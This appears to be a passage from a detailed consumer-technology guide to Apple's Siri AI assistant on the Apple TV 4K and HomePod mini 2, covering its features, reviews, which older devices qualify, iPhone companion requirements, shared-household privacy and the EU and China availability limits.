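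To answer the Emmy question, Siri AI has to find out who won this year, keep only Apple's shows, and match them to titles it can display. Siri Classic searched a fixed set of fields, and awards weren't among the ones Apple listed in 2015. A viewer would probably have had to look up the winners on a phone and then ask for each show by name.

The suggestions are a smaller addition, but they help people who don't know what they want. With Siri Classic, those people could ask "What should I watch?" and get recommendations based on what they had already watched, according to an older Apple page. The new suggestions are based on the last answer instead, so someone who mostly watches crime dramas can ask about the Emmys and end up browsing comedies.

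Of the two questions for use during playback, the one about a filming location is easier because the assistant can look up the answer. Siri Classic could answer some questions of that kind, and Apple's Hong Kong page for the new box, which advertises plain Siri, still suggests asking how high a mountain is. For the question about a 15-year-old, the assistant has to know what is playing to understand "this", and then judge whether it is suitable. An official age rating gives a cut-off, but a parent may care more about whether the problem is swearing or a murder.

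When a viewer asks "What did she just say?", Siri Classic rewinds the film 10 seconds and turns on subtitles, but it can't explain the dialogue. Siri AI can explain the plot to a viewer who has lost track, and its overlay lets the film stay on screen.

To answer the last request in the table, Siri AI has to search the user's messages, which requires an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence. Siri Classic on the Apple TV could recognise up to six people by voice and tailor its recommendations to each of them, but it based these on viewing history and didn't consider what a friend had recommended in a text message.

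### From spoken words to playback

"Play the show Alinda recommended" sounds like a simple command, but it takes several steps. Apple describes only the request and the result, so the middle of this list is what the job seems to require:

1. The viewer says "Siri" or holds down the button on the remote. During setup, the new box asks its owner to say a few familiar phrases as a microphone test. Jewiss (2026), in *Apple TV 4K (2026) Review*, kept the box in an open TV stand and found that it could hear from the sofa, but warned that a closed cabinet might be different.
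2. Siri AI works out who is speaking, because two people in one home may each know an Alinda.
3. It searches that person's messages, through their iPhone, for the recommendation.
4. It turns the message into an exact title. This is easy if Alinda wrote "watch *Pluribus*" and harder if she wrote "that new thing with the woman from *Better Call Saul*".
5. It finds a service that carries the show, preferably one the household pays for, and gets that service's app to play the right episode.

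A mistake at any step makes the whole request fail. If each of the last four steps independently worked 90% of the time, the request would succeed only about 66% of the time. The Emmy question can fail in fewer places, because it doesn't involve anyone's messages and ends with a page of posters that the viewer can correct or ignore.

The final step also depends on other companies, because a streaming app has to accept a request for a particular title and keep track of where the viewer left off. Even then the video may not play properly, which a better assistant wouldn't fix. In *Apple TV 4K 2026*, Tsai (2026) complained that the existing Apple TV sometimes failed to play a programme at all, or switched to a different episode after a commercial break.

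### Which streaming services does it search?

Apple hasn't made this clear. In 2015 it named five services that Siri could search, including Netflix and Hulu. The part of the 2026 release about Siri AI mentions only Apple's own service.

The name "Apple TV" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the box, an app on the box or Apple's streaming service. Apple's sample question about "Apple TV shows" at the Emmys presumably refers to the service. If so, a list of only Apple's shows would be correct and wouldn't be evidence of favouritism.

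A more suggestive picture in the same release shows Siri AI offering nature documentaries "available on Apple TV" and naming *Prehistoric Planet*, *The Elephant Queen* and *Earthsounds*, all released by Apple's service. But the picture's description doesn't include the viewer's question, and companies usually advertise with their own programmes. A viewer could easily test at home whether Siri AI favours Apple's programmes by asking for nature documentaries without naming a service and seeing whether Netflix's *Our Planet* appears.

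Siri AI takes its poster art from the Apple TV app, though, and if it also relies on the app for its list of titles, those from services that share little with the app could be hard to find by voice. Tsai called the Apple TV's search bad and felt that its interface hid the shows people were in the middle of watching while "constantly promoting what Apple wants me to watch". Tsai wrote this on October 13, a month before Siri AI reached the device, so the complaints are about the old search and interface.

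The best evidence on starting playback in other companies' apps comes from the iPhone. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's September announcement, in which Apple promised that people could keep using Siri with apps that already supported it, for instance to play a book on Audible. Apple said Siri AI would soon do more in three other apps, none of them a streaming service: Microsoft Outlook, the note-taking app Notability and the travel planner Tripsy.

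Siri AI on the television probably works with the streaming apps that worked with Siri Classic. It would be odd if it could start an audiobook in Amazon's Audible but couldn't open a film in an app that Siri had searched since 2015. It is still unclear whether Siri AI can reach every service a household pays for and rank those services' shows fairly against Apple's.

### Music on the HomePod mini 2

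In a press release reprinted by MacDailyNews, Apple says Siri AI will help with music on the HomePod mini 2 by using world knowledge for "richer music discovery", finding a song that a friend recommended in a text, and holding a back-and-forth conversation.

The first promise is the vaguest because Apple gives no sample request for it. World knowledge ought to help when someone can describe a song but can't name it. Siri Classic could already do some of this. When Apple introduced Apple Music in 2015, it demonstrated a request for the song from the film *Selma*. Siri AI may cope with vaguer descriptions, but Apple doesn't explain what makes the new version richer. This part should work even for people without a recent iPhone, once someone has turned on Siri AI for the speaker.

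Finding a song in a text works much like finding Alinda's show, and it needs a recent iPhone or iPad. Apple also gives examples outside music, such as finding a recipe in an email and adding ingredients to a shopping list.

Conversation may matter more on the HomePod than on the Apple TV. An Apple TV can show a screen full of posters, but a HomePod has to read its suggestions aloud. Hearing one or two and replying "something slower" or "the live version" is quicker than listening to ten album titles in a row.

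Siri AI adds the ability to search a person's messages for something they only half remember. The HomePod mini 2 can also recognise up to six people by voice and connect to each person's own device, so that a request for "my favourites" doesn't bring up someone else's. Apple presents this alongside Siri AI's abilities, but Siri Classic already recognised six voices on the Apple TV and could tell people apart on the original HomePod mini.

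Apple's description of music discovery doesn't name any music service, so a Spotify subscriber, for example, can't tell from it whether they would get the same help as an Apple Music subscriber.

### What reviewers found on the Apple TV

The earliest press account is Engadget's *Apple TV 4K and HomePod mini 2 hands-on* (Steele, 2026), published about four hours after Apple's press release and a month before the Apple TV went on sale. Steele listened to the new audio features with Siri as a "binge-watching companion". Like Apple's own demonstrations, a short session on announcement day can show what a feature looks like when it works, but not how often it fails in people's homes.

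TechRadar published a longer test on November 12, the day before the box went on sale. Matt Bolton, who has used Apple's TV boxes since 2012, spent 10 days with the new one for *I reviewed the new Apple TV 4K (4th Gen)*. He found Siri AI "inconsistent and not smart enough even at its best", and too inconsistent to be a useful upgrade. The review also suggests that the box had Siri AI at launch, because Bolton was using it before the box went on sale.

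Bolton complains that Siri AI handles requests inconsistently and that its answers are weak even when it works properly. Bug fixes during the beta may be enough to make it consistent, but Apple may have to improve the underlying models to get better answers.

The second review came from a sister site, Tom's Guide. In *Apple TV 4K (4th generation) review*, Mike Prospero concluded that Siri "still falls well short of Gemini and Alexa+" at finding what people want to watch. Gemini is Google's assistant and Alexa+ is Amazon's, and both companies sell cheaper streaming devices. The review describes the box as having access to the improved Siri and calls it a work in progress, so Prospero's title, "Still waiting on Siri", probably means he was waiting for the assistant to improve rather than to arrive.

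Other reviewers were more positive. MacDailyNews' launch-day roundup, *New Apple TV 4K reviews* (2026), describes reactions to the Siri AI beta as mixed. Hardy (2026), in *Why new Apple TV 4K is worth its hefty price*, counts a "smarter Siri" among the improvements that justify the cost, along with speed and sound.

These opinions are largely compatible, because Siri AI can easily be smarter than Siri Classic, which had changed little in years, and still be worse than Alexa+. Hardy's judgement will be more useful to someone replacing an older Apple TV, and Prospero's to someone choosing between Apple, Google and Amazon.

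The look of the results has been better received. Tsai (2026), in *tvOS 27.2.1*, quotes Steven Aquino of the website Curb Cuts, who loved Siri AI's white text on a black background. Aquino found it easy to read on a 77-inch OLED television, a type of screen that shows very deep blacks. Legible text is useful on a device people read from across the room.

### What users found on other Apple devices

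People using Siri AI on phones and tablets have given more detailed reports. These are only indirect evidence about the Apple TV, but they help explain which of Apple's four kinds of request are likely to work best.

Siri AI seems most useful for quick questions during a film. Federico Viticci of MacStories, quoted in Tsai's September post, called it "perfect" for checking an actor's age while watching a movie, because the answers are quick and short. He also thought that its models were worse than the competition and that it couldn't replace ChatGPT for anything complicated. Apple designed the television overlay for similar quick questions.

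Searching personal information can also work well. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) describes asking Siri AI whether they had ever donated to an app called Blip. It answered in a second or two. Without being told where to look, it found a thank-you email from July 23, 2025, and a reminder to donate, marked as completed four days later. Finding Alinda's recommendation takes the same kind of search, but the television then has to identify the show and play it.

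The same user had less luck on long walks, when they listen to tech podcasts and rely on Siri for many small jobs. They found that the new version had become "very hit or miss". Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, considers Siri AI better than its predecessor but still clearly in a testing phase, with bugs that come and go. Both accounts fit Bolton's complaint about the television, which suggests that Siri AI is inconsistent in general, not only on tvOS.

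The closest comparison is probably HomeView, Apple's new smart display. It also serves a whole household and depends on an iPhone or iPad for personal information, but it identifies people by their faces. Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026) describes a video review that went wrong because of the assistant. A day later, MacDailyNews' *Apple’s HomeView draws early praise for design but faces sharp criticism* (2026) reported that early users liked the hardware but objected to Siri AI and the reliance on an iPhone.

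### How well can this kind of search work?

For comparison, Netflix has tested its own AI voice search, which Janko Roettgers tried for several days for The Verge, in an article quoted by 9to5Mac. When Roettgers asked for "date night movies from the '80s", it suggested *The Breakfast Club*. When they then said they liked Brian Eno's music and asked what to watch, it suggested *Abstract: The Art of Design*, a documentary series about designers.

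The second request is more impressive, because an ordinary search by title, genre or cast would not connect a musician's fans with a series about design. Roettgers called the feature "remarkable" after deliberately giving it harder requests than most people would make.

Netflix has an easier job, however, because it searches only its own catalogue, which it knows thoroughly, and can play anything it finds. Siri AI may have to search many catalogues and work with apps that Apple doesn't control. If it worked, it would also be more useful, since viewers often don't know which service has the film they want. Apple could reasonably argue that a slightly worse search across every service is better than an excellent search of one, but it would first have to say which services Siri AI covers.

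### The speaker is mostly untested

Siri AI has had far less independent testing on the HomePod mini 2, where it is still available only in test software. When Steele (2026) reviewed the speaker on November 19 in *Apple HomePod mini 2 review*, the assistant was "still in the works". Steele had used Siri as a companion at the hands-on five weeks earlier.

On December 4, Jewiss (2026) still treated Siri AI as a future feature in *HomePod Mini 2 Review*, and thought the speaker wasn't much of an upgrade yet but would be "much more compelling" once the assistant arrived. Jewiss may be right, but Bolton and Prospero, who both used the new Apple TV, considered Siri one of its weak points.

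## Which older Apple TVs and HomePods get Siri AI?

Every Apple TV 4K from 2021 or later gets Siri AI, but Apple has announced it for only one HomePod, the HomePod mini 2. The original HomePod mini, which Apple was still selling in the summer of 2026, stays on Siri Classic. The 2015 Apple TV HD and the first Apple TV 4K also stay on Siri Classic because they can't install tvOS 27.

On October 13, Apple extended Siri AI to both older Apple TV 4K models that can run tvOS 27, according to *Your Apple TV 4K Just Got An Unexpected Big Upgrade* (Adorno, 2026). Apple's developer site limits tvOS 27 to the "Apple TV 4K (2nd generation or later)", according to Cult of Mac's *Will your Apple TV run tvOS 27?* On October 14, Apple told 9to5Mac that the original HomePod mini would not get Siri AI, according to *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini* (Christoffel, 2026).

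| Device | Chip | Siri AI | Apple's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple TV HD (2015) | A8 | No | Developer site, via Cult of Mac |
| Apple TV 4K, first generation (2017) | A10X Fusion | No | Developer site, via Cult of Mac |
| Apple TV 4K, second generation (2021) | A12 Bionic | Yes | October 13 announcement, via Adorno |
| Apple TV 4K, third generation (2022) | A15 Bionic | Yes | October 13 announcement, via Adorno |
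| Apple TV 4K, fourth generation (2026) | A19 | Yes | Press release from Apple |
| HomePod, first generation (2018) | A8 | Not stated | No announcement for this model |
| Original HomePod mini (2020) | S5 | No | Statement to 9to5Mac, via Christoffel |
| HomePod, second generation (2023) | S7 | Not stated | No announcement for this model |
| HomePod mini 2 (2026) | S10 | Yes, but only in test software by December 4 | Technical specifications from Apple |

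The table leaves out the boxes that Apple sold before 2015, which never had Siri.

### Two Apple TVs that can't run tvOS 27

In June, Apple dropped support for the Apple TV HD and the first Apple TV 4K in tvOS 27. Four months later, it became clear that this decision would also determine who got Siri AI. Tom's Guide's *tvOS 27 cuts off two Apple TV devices* described tvOS 27 as the first update in years to end support for any Apple TV. When tvOS 27 came out in September, the first Apple TV 4K was about nine years old and the Apple TV HD almost eleven. But Apple sold the HD until 2022, so its last buyers got only about four years of new tvOS versions.

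In June the loss looked small. Tom's Guide called the new features minimal and listed faster AirPlay connections, smoother animations and larger text among them. Cult of Mac told owners of the two boxes that they were probably stuck on tvOS 26. That version still plays video and has Siri Classic, so many owners could reasonably have kept their old box. The cut-off became more important in November, when tvOS 27.2.1 brought Siri AI to the 2021 and 2022 models.

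Among TV boxes, Apple drew only one line: if a box can run tvOS 27, it gets Siri AI.

### The surprise of October 13

Before October, much of the coverage suggested a stricter cut-off. Days after WWDC, T3's *Apple TV quietly gets a major update, but older models miss out* predicted that nearly all existing Apple TVs would go without Siri AI. In August, T3's *Siri AI "confirmed" for Apple TV after references found in tvOS 27* still warned that people might have to buy a new box to get it.

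The most sensible argument for this view was about the chips. An iPhone needs at least an A17 Pro to run Apple Intelligence, and the newest Apple TV then on sale had an A15 Bionic. eWeek made this comparison in August but reasonably considered it unclear whether Siri AI would require the new box.

MacTrast's *tvOS 27 Beta Code Indicates Siri AI Is Coming to HomePod* relied on a weaker clue. The beta code mentioned the N1, Apple's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip. No Apple TV or HomePod then on sale had an N1, so the article concluded that users would probably need new hardware. The mention was decent evidence that Apple was working on a new device, but a wireless chip doesn't run an assistant, so it gave no reason to think Siri AI would need that device.

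9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 to add Siri AI for Apple TV 4K* reasoned from Apple's silence that Siri AI would be exclusive to hardware Apple couldn't yet talk about, which the writer had long assumed. An Apple director had told TechRadar that the company wanted people to feel they were using "one Siri" on all their devices, yet Apple had left out the Apple TV and the HomePod. Apple did wait for the new box before announcing Siri AI for televisions, but it then gave the assistant to the older boxes too.

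The Apple Watch had already qualified for Siri AI despite its slow chip. O'Boyle's *Is your Apple device getting Siri AI soon?* lists the Apple Watch Series 9 and later, the Ultra 2 and later, and the SE 3 as compatible. A watch can't run Apple's larger models, so Apple requires owners to pair it with an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence. The older Apple TVs also depend on a companion device.

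On the day of the announcement, Bonk (2026) reported in *Some older Apple TV models are also getting Siri AI* that support went back to the 2021 Apple TV 4K. AppleInsider (2026) noted in *That five-year-old Apple TV 4K is getting Siri AI* that this saved owners from spending $299 on a new one.

Adorno also told owners of older Apple TVs that they could try Siri AI early by installing the tvOS 27.2 beta. This probably did not work, since even the finished tvOS 27.2 did not bring Siri AI to those models.

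Neither the older Apple TVs nor the new one gets all of Apple Intelligence. According to Adorno, Apple left out the tools for making custom emoji and pictures, the writing tools and Safari's AI features. Few people will miss these on a television, and the Apple TV doesn't have Safari.

### CNET's mistake about the original HomePod mini

On October 14, the day after Apple's announcement, CNET reported that the "current S5-powered HomePod Mini" would also get Siri AI before the end of the year, around the same time as iOS 27.2. Apple lists the S5 as the chip in the original HomePod mini, so CNET can't have meant the HomePod mini 2.

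Christoffel thought the news was unlikely because Apple had provided no evidence for it. CNET then corrected its story, and Apple told 9to5Mac that Siri AI would be exclusive to the HomePod mini 2. Christoffel's article, which covers both the correction and the statement, appeared at 10:30 a.m. Pacific time that day and was last updated about 17 minutes later, so CNET's error stood for a few hours at most.

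AppleInsider's *No, Siri AI is not coming to the first-generation HomePod mini* (2026) reports that the site confirmed the exclusion itself, so 9to5Mac is not the only source. Hardy (2026), in *Original HomePod mini won't get Siri AI*, also told owners that they would be limited to the classic version of Siri.

CNET may have confused the old speaker with the old TV boxes. Its story's web address mentions Siri AI coming to older Apple devices, which was true of the Apple TVs. An update later in the year, around version 27.2, is also close to what those boxes got. This is a guess, but the mistake would have been easy to make the day after Apple announced so many home products.

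The false sentence still appears in Christoffel's article, which quotes it to correct it. Someone who sees only that sentence in a search result could be misled.

Apple's product page calls the new speaker "HomePod mini" in several places and "HomePod mini 2" in the part about Siri AI, so an owner of the 2020 speaker could easily think the page describes theirs. Apple's support page for the original is clearer because it mentions only Siri, not Siri AI.

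The names matter most to people buying a discounted or second-hand speaker. Both generations come in white, blue and midnight and look almost the same, so a buyer should check the model name on the box.

### Why the old TV box and not the old speaker?

Apple announced the original HomePod mini in October 2020 and the second-generation Apple TV 4K in April 2021. People who bought that Apple TV in 2021 were about to get Siri AI for free, but the original HomePod mini would never get it. Apple was still selling the HomePod mini in the summer of 2026, so some buyers learned this within months of their purchase.

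Apple confirmed the exclusion to 9to5Mac and AppleInsider, but neither site's summary of Apple's response includes a reason. Everything below is inferred from the hardware and from how Apple has treated other devices.

Computing power is a more likely explanation for the difference than the chips' age. The A12 Bionic in the 2021 Apple TV 4K is a phone chip with six processor cores, while the S5 is a watch chip with two, designed to run all day on a very small battery. The A12 is also older, having first appeared in iPhones in 2018, a year before the S5 appeared in a watch.

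Memory only partly explains which devices get Siri AI. Before the new devices came out, Cult of Mac argued that HomePods lacked the processor speed and memory that Siri AI needs. That was right about the original HomePod mini, but the same argument would have wrongly ruled out the older Apple TVs and the HomePod mini 2. A device needs 8GB of memory to run Siri AI by itself. Adorno puts the 2022 Apple TV at 4GB and the new one at 8GB, though MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026) calls the 8GB figure only "very likely".

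Apple has promised Siri AI for the HomePod mini 2, even though *Siri-Update* (Schock, 2026) reports that the speaker has only 2GB of memory, half as much as the 2022 Apple TV. The 8GB requirement evidently doesn't apply when another device does the demanding processing. There may be a lower minimum that the original HomePod mini doesn't meet. Apple doesn't list either speaker's memory in its specifications.

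The best clue is Apple's list of supported watches. The oldest, the Series 9 and the first Ultra 2, use the S9 chip. Earlier watches can't get Siri AI, even when paired with the latest iPhone. If Apple applies the same minimum to its speakers, the HomePod mini 2 would qualify with its S10, while the original's S5 would fall well short. The Apple TVs have phone chips, so this limit wouldn't affect them.

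There is a plausible technical reason for a limit at that point. When Apple introduced the S9 in 2023, it said the chip could process some Siri requests on the watch itself, which earlier watches couldn't do. The S10 is closely related to the S9, and MacRumors traces the S10's design to the iPhone 14 Pro's A16 Bionic, which makes it several years more modern than the S5.

Even so, the S5 might be powerful enough. If an iPhone and Apple's servers do the difficult processing, the speaker mostly has to recognise its wake word, pass on the request and play the answer. The original HomePod mini has done this with Siri Classic since 2020. Siri AI may require more processing on the speaker, perhaps to handle speech or produce a more natural voice. According to O'Boyle, adjusting the pace and expressiveness of Siri AI's speech takes an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or a similarly powerful device.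 But Apple hasn't explained how it divides the work between the speaker and the phone.

Apple also had a commercial reason to leave out the original HomePod mini. Apart from Siri AI, the new speaker gives owners of the original few reasons to upgrade. The new Apple TV has plenty of other hardware improvements, so Apple could give Siri AI to older boxes and still sell new ones.

A chip limit that Apple already used for its watches seems a likelier main cause than sales. If Apple had cared only about selling hardware, it would have kept Siri AI off the older Apple TVs too, since a replacement costs twice as much as a HomePod mini 2. Still, the prospect of selling new speakers may have given Apple little reason to look for a way around the limit.

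### The full-size HomePods

Apple still sells the second-generation HomePod, at more than twice the price of the HomePod mini 2, but hasn't promised Siri AI for it. Taken literally, Apple's statement to 9to5Mac that the feature is exclusive to the HomePod mini 2 rules out the larger speaker. But Apple was responding to a mistaken report about the original mini and may not have had the larger model in mind, so the table lists its status as "not stated".

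The hardware also suggests that this HomePod won't get Siri AI. Cult of Mac identifies the chip as an S7 from 2021, two generations older than the S9. If Apple applies the watch limit to its speakers, a software update won't bring Siri AI to this HomePod, and people who want it in a full-size speaker will have to wait for a new model.

The first-generation HomePod from 2018 has even worse prospects. It uses the same A8 chip as the Apple TV HD, which Apple has now dropped. In June, Appleosophy noted that the speaker was still receiving updates, but the writer expected those to end and did not think it would support Siri AI. This was only an opinion, but nothing since has contradicted it.

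The summary of AppleInsider's article excludes the "first generation HomePod with the S5 chip", which almost certainly means the original HomePod mini rather than the 2018 HomePod. The original mini has the S5 chip, and the article's headline names that model.

Owners of the second-generation HomePod can partly work around this by using it as a speaker for the new Apple TV 4K and talking to Siri AI through the Apple TV's built-in microphones. Both devices listen for the same wake word, so the button on the remote may be a more reliable way to reach Siri AI.

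## What does Siri AI need in order to work on these devices?

A household needs at least one recent iPhone or iPad with Siri AI turned on before it can use the assistant on an Apple TV 4K, and very probably on a HomePod mini 2 too. Anyone who wants Siri AI to search their messages or mail needs such a device of their own. These rules probably exclude EU households for now, because Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads there.

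The table combines Apple's conditions with press reports. The HomePod column relies mostly on reports about test software, so details could change before the final release.

| Requirement | Apple TV 4K (2021, 2022 and 2026) | HomePod mini 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | tvOS 27.2.1 (the 2026 box reportedly had Siri AI in its own build of 27.2) | HomePod Software 27.3 with iOS 27.3, both still in testing on December 4 |
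| Companion device | The home owner's Apple Intelligence iPhone or iPad, with Siri AI on | A paired Apple Intelligence iPhone or iPad |
| Language | One that Siri AI supports | English at first |
| Region | Probably not the EU or mainland China | Selected countries, including the US, the UK, Canada and Australia |
| Account, for voice recognition | Each person's Apple Account | Each person's Apple Account, with two-factor authentication |
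| Where to turn it on | Settings on the box, under General and Siri | The Home app |

Apple TV owners can check which version of Siri is running in the Siri settings. According to Apple, the word "beta" on the logo there means Siri AI. The speaker has no screen, so its switch appears in the Home app after the update, Schock reports.

The companion device has to be fairly new. Apple lists the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, every iPhone 16 model and later, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo. The ordinary iPhone 15 doesn't qualify. Apple also lists every iPad with an M1 chip or later, plus the iPad mini with an A17 Pro or A20 Pro. Apple Intelligence takes up to 8GB of storage on most of these devices and up to 14GB on the most powerful ones, which could be a problem on a phone that's nearly full.

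### Whose phone counts?

An Apple Watch that supports Apple Intelligence uses the same version of Siri as its paired iPhone. That rule is less simple to apply to a speaker or a television, because several people share it and their phones may be years apart in age.

On the Apple TV, Siri AI depends on the iPhone or iPad of the home owner, the person who administers the household in Apple's Home app. Charlton reports that this device must support Apple Intelligence and have the latest software, Siri AI turned on and a supported language selected. By Charlton's account, another family member's newer phone isn't enough.

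The fourth-generation Apple TV 4K seems to need a companion device too, even though it has the chip and memory to run Apple Intelligence models. After describing that box's wake words, Apple's support page on Siri says that "these Apple TV models" can use Siri AI from tvOS 27.2.1 "when paired with device that has Siri AI enabled". The plural suggests that Apple also had the older boxes in mind, and the version number fits them better. But neither Apple's sentence nor Charlton's summary of the setup rules makes an exception for the new box.

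Apple added the older Apple TV 4K models to its list of Siri AI requirements on November 13, the day they got the assistant, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI is coming to Apple TV 4K, including models from 2021* (2026).

AppleInsider reported that developers could talk to Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 as long as they had a paired iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence, and Levytam gave the same condition. This was very probably the "catch" in Morgan's headline of December 2. Schock, who covered the same update a day earlier, used the German word for "catch", *Haken*, to describe the rule that personal requests work only through an iPhone or iPad.

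Apple hasn't said whose device the speaker needs. It's most likely the home owner's, because Apple requires the owner's device for the Apple TV and for another AI feature in the Home app, which writes descriptions of security camera recordings. To use that feature, the owner must have an iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence and pay for an iCloud+ storage plan.

### An example with two people

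Suppose Apple has released the finished software, and Priya and Tom live in the US and share a HomePod mini 2. Priya owns the home in the Home app and has an iPhone 17 with Siri AI turned on. Tom has an iPhone 14.

Priya can ask the speaker to find a song a friend texted her, or to set a reminder tied to an event in her calendar. The speaker recognises her voice and uses her iPhone to find the song or event. Tom can't make the same requests about his messages and calendar, because his phone doesn't support Apple Intelligence.

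Tom still gets much of the new assistant. In the announcement reprinted by MacDailyNews, Apple promises that once Siri AI is on, people without a suitable phone will also get its general knowledge, conversations and improved music discovery. Tom can ask who wrote a song, follow up with a question about the album, then ask for something similar.

Turning on Siri AI for Priya might also stop the speaker from reading Tom's messages aloud, which Siri Classic could do through an older iPhone. Apple describes the new assistant's connection to Messages as a feature for people with Apple Intelligence devices, and it doesn't say whether the old feature will still work for everyone else.

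If Tom owns the home instead, the Apple TV rule means his iPhone 14 would keep Siri AI off the television, whatever phone Priya has. The speaker would also stay on Siri Classic if it follows the same rule. Tom might not have to replace his phone, because an iPad of his with an M1 chip should also qualify.

Apple's promise to people without a recent phone covers only the HomePod mini 2. The same probably holds for the Apple TV, since answering a question about award-winning comedies doesn't require personal data.

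### Where does the work happen?

Apple has explained only parts of this. In the table, the middle column is an inference from Apple's statements and the hardware.

| Part of the job | Where it probably happens | What Apple has said |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the wake word | Speaker or box | Speech doesn't leave the home before someone activates Siri (said of the HomePod mini 2) |
| Recognising the person | Speaker or box | Nothing about where the comparison takes place |
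| Searching messages, mail and apps | That person's iPhone or iPad | Siri AI's search index works entirely on the device |
| Looking up facts | Online | Siri AI gets current information from the web |
| Interpreting the request and composing an answer | Companion device, Apple's servers or both | Its AI models run on devices and on servers |

The servers are part of Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple built for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The HomePod mini 2 almost certainly has too little memory to run the main models. The new Apple TV might be able to run some of them, but Apple hasn't said that it does.

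MacRumors' guide to the HomePod mini 2 says the speaker needs a connected Apple Intelligence device "for processing power". If this applies to every request, Priya's phone would process even Tom's general questions, and Siri AI might stop working for him when she takes the phone to the office. If the speaker can send general questions straight to Apple's servers, Tom could still ask them while she is out.

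Apple's promise to people like Tom is consistent with both possibilities, and so is the word "paired", because a phone can stay paired with a speaker that is miles away. Once the finished software is out, an owner could find out by turning off every companion device in the house and asking the speaker a general question.

In a comment featured by 9to5Mac in August, reader Jason Moriarty argued that the HomePod should rely on other devices even more, always using a nearby device's processing power. Moriarty described a familiar annoyance in which the iPhone hears a request first, but the HomePod takes over and then tells the user to ask the iPhone. Siri AI's design should prevent some of these failures, at least for people with a suitable phone.

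Apple also sets daily limits for features that rely on its server models, including Siri AI, and plans to sell expanded access. The limits vary with factors such as the complexity of the request and demand on the system. Apple doesn't explain how it counts requests on a shared device. If Tom's questions count against Priya's allowance, her family could use up her limit before she gets home.

### How a voice is matched to a person

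Apple's instructions for voice recognition on these devices date from before Siri AI, but they explain how the matching is set up. On a HomePod, according to Apple's user guide, the home owner first turns on listening for the wake word. Each member of the household then does the following on their own iPhone or iPad:

1. Turn on two-factor authentication for their Apple Account, so that signing in takes more than a password.
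2. Let Siri use iCloud, Apple's online storage and syncing service.
3. Set the device to the same language as the HomePod.
4. Turn on Recognize My Voice under their name in the Home app.

The Apple TV works in much the same way. According to Apple's guide for tvOS 26, Siri recognises the voice associated with the Apple Account on a person's iPhone or iPad.

The iCloud requirement suggests that a person teaches Siri their voice on the phone and that Apple then syncs a voice profile to the speaker. The speaker can compare each request with its profiles and use the matching person's phone. Apple doesn't describe the comparison or say how often the speaker picks the wrong person.

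Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* warns that voice recognition can go wrong when two Apple Accounts in a home use the same voice, as might happen if someone has separate accounts for work and home. That person may need to turn off recognition for one of the accounts. Two sisters who sound alike could plausibly cause a similar problem, but Apple doesn't mention this.

### Privacy in a shared room

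Apple's published promises are mainly about what Apple itself can learn. They offer less protection against other people in the room.

Apple's Irish page for the HomePod mini 2 describes Siri rather than Siri AI. Apple says there that it links requests to a random identifier instead of the user's Apple Account. When someone asks to hear their messages or notes, their iPhone handles the request without revealing the contents to Apple.

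For Siri AI, Apple says that Private Cloud Compute doesn't store personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that outside experts can check this. A promise that outsiders can check is better than an ordinary privacy policy. But it also implies that some personal data can leave the home, for example when a server has to read part of an email to answer a question about it.

Voice recognition limits who can ask about Priya's email, but everyone within earshot can hear the answer, and on a television they may be able to read it too. If Priya asks when a parcel will arrive and the speaker reads out the name of the shop, Tom may overhear and guess what his birthday present is.

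Voice recognition is also weaker protection than a passcode, because it judges how similar a voice is instead of checking for an exact match. Someone who doesn't want a shared speaker to reach their messages can leave Recognize My Voice off. They should then get roughly what Tom gets, which is general answers and conversation without personal context.

### The European Union

Apple introduced Siri AI on June 8 and announced the same day that people in the EU wouldn't get it on iPhones or iPads with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors.

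In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that once it offered Siri AI in the EU, regulators would make it give every rival assistant direct access to private data and the power to control other apps. It proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let rivals use the same features more safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI while introducing this system over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission refused this and every other proposal.

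This is only Apple's account of the negotiation, and Apple has an interest in blaming the regulator. The 18 months may help explain the refusal, since Siri AI would have had a long head start over the assistants the law is supposed to help. Apple's security concern is reasonable, because a hijacked assistant that can read messages and make purchases could do serious damage.

The delay apparently continues. Apple's requirements page for the 27.0 software has a section for EU residents that mentions photo editing, image generation and browsing features on iPhones and iPads, but not Siri AI. On December 1, SmartHome Kompass reported that Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 still had no date in Germany.

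In June, Apple said EU users wouldn't have Siri AI on the Apple Watch because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. The statement doesn't mention speakers or TV boxes, which weren't yet due to get Siri AI. But the Apple TV and HomePod mini 2 also need a companion iPhone or iPad, so they should lack Siri AI in the EU for the same reason. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) lists the Apple Watch among the devices that do get Siri AI in the EU, but Apple's statement is the better source.

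EU buyers can't be sure that a Mac will work in place of an iPhone or iPad, even though Apple offers Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro in the EU. MacRumors' guide includes the Mac among the devices that can give the speaker personal context, but Apple's announcement of the HomePod mini 2 names only the iPhone and iPad. Charlton's account of the Apple TV rules also names only those two.

The EU delay is probably why Apple's Irish page advertises only "Siri" for the new speaker, but it can't explain the similar wording on the Malaysian page. Apple defines the EU as the 27 member states, so this delay doesn't apply to the UK.

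### China and the supported languages

Apple Intelligence doesn't currently work on supported devices bought in mainland China. A device bought elsewhere loses it only if its user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there, so a visitor with a foreign phone and account should keep it.

An Apple TV or HomePod mini 2 in mainland China would normally lack a working companion device, so it presumably can't use Siri AI either. Apple attributes the wait to regulatory requirements. It says devices people already own will get a core set of Apple Intelligence features once it can offer them there, but it gives no date and doesn't say whether Siri AI will be included.

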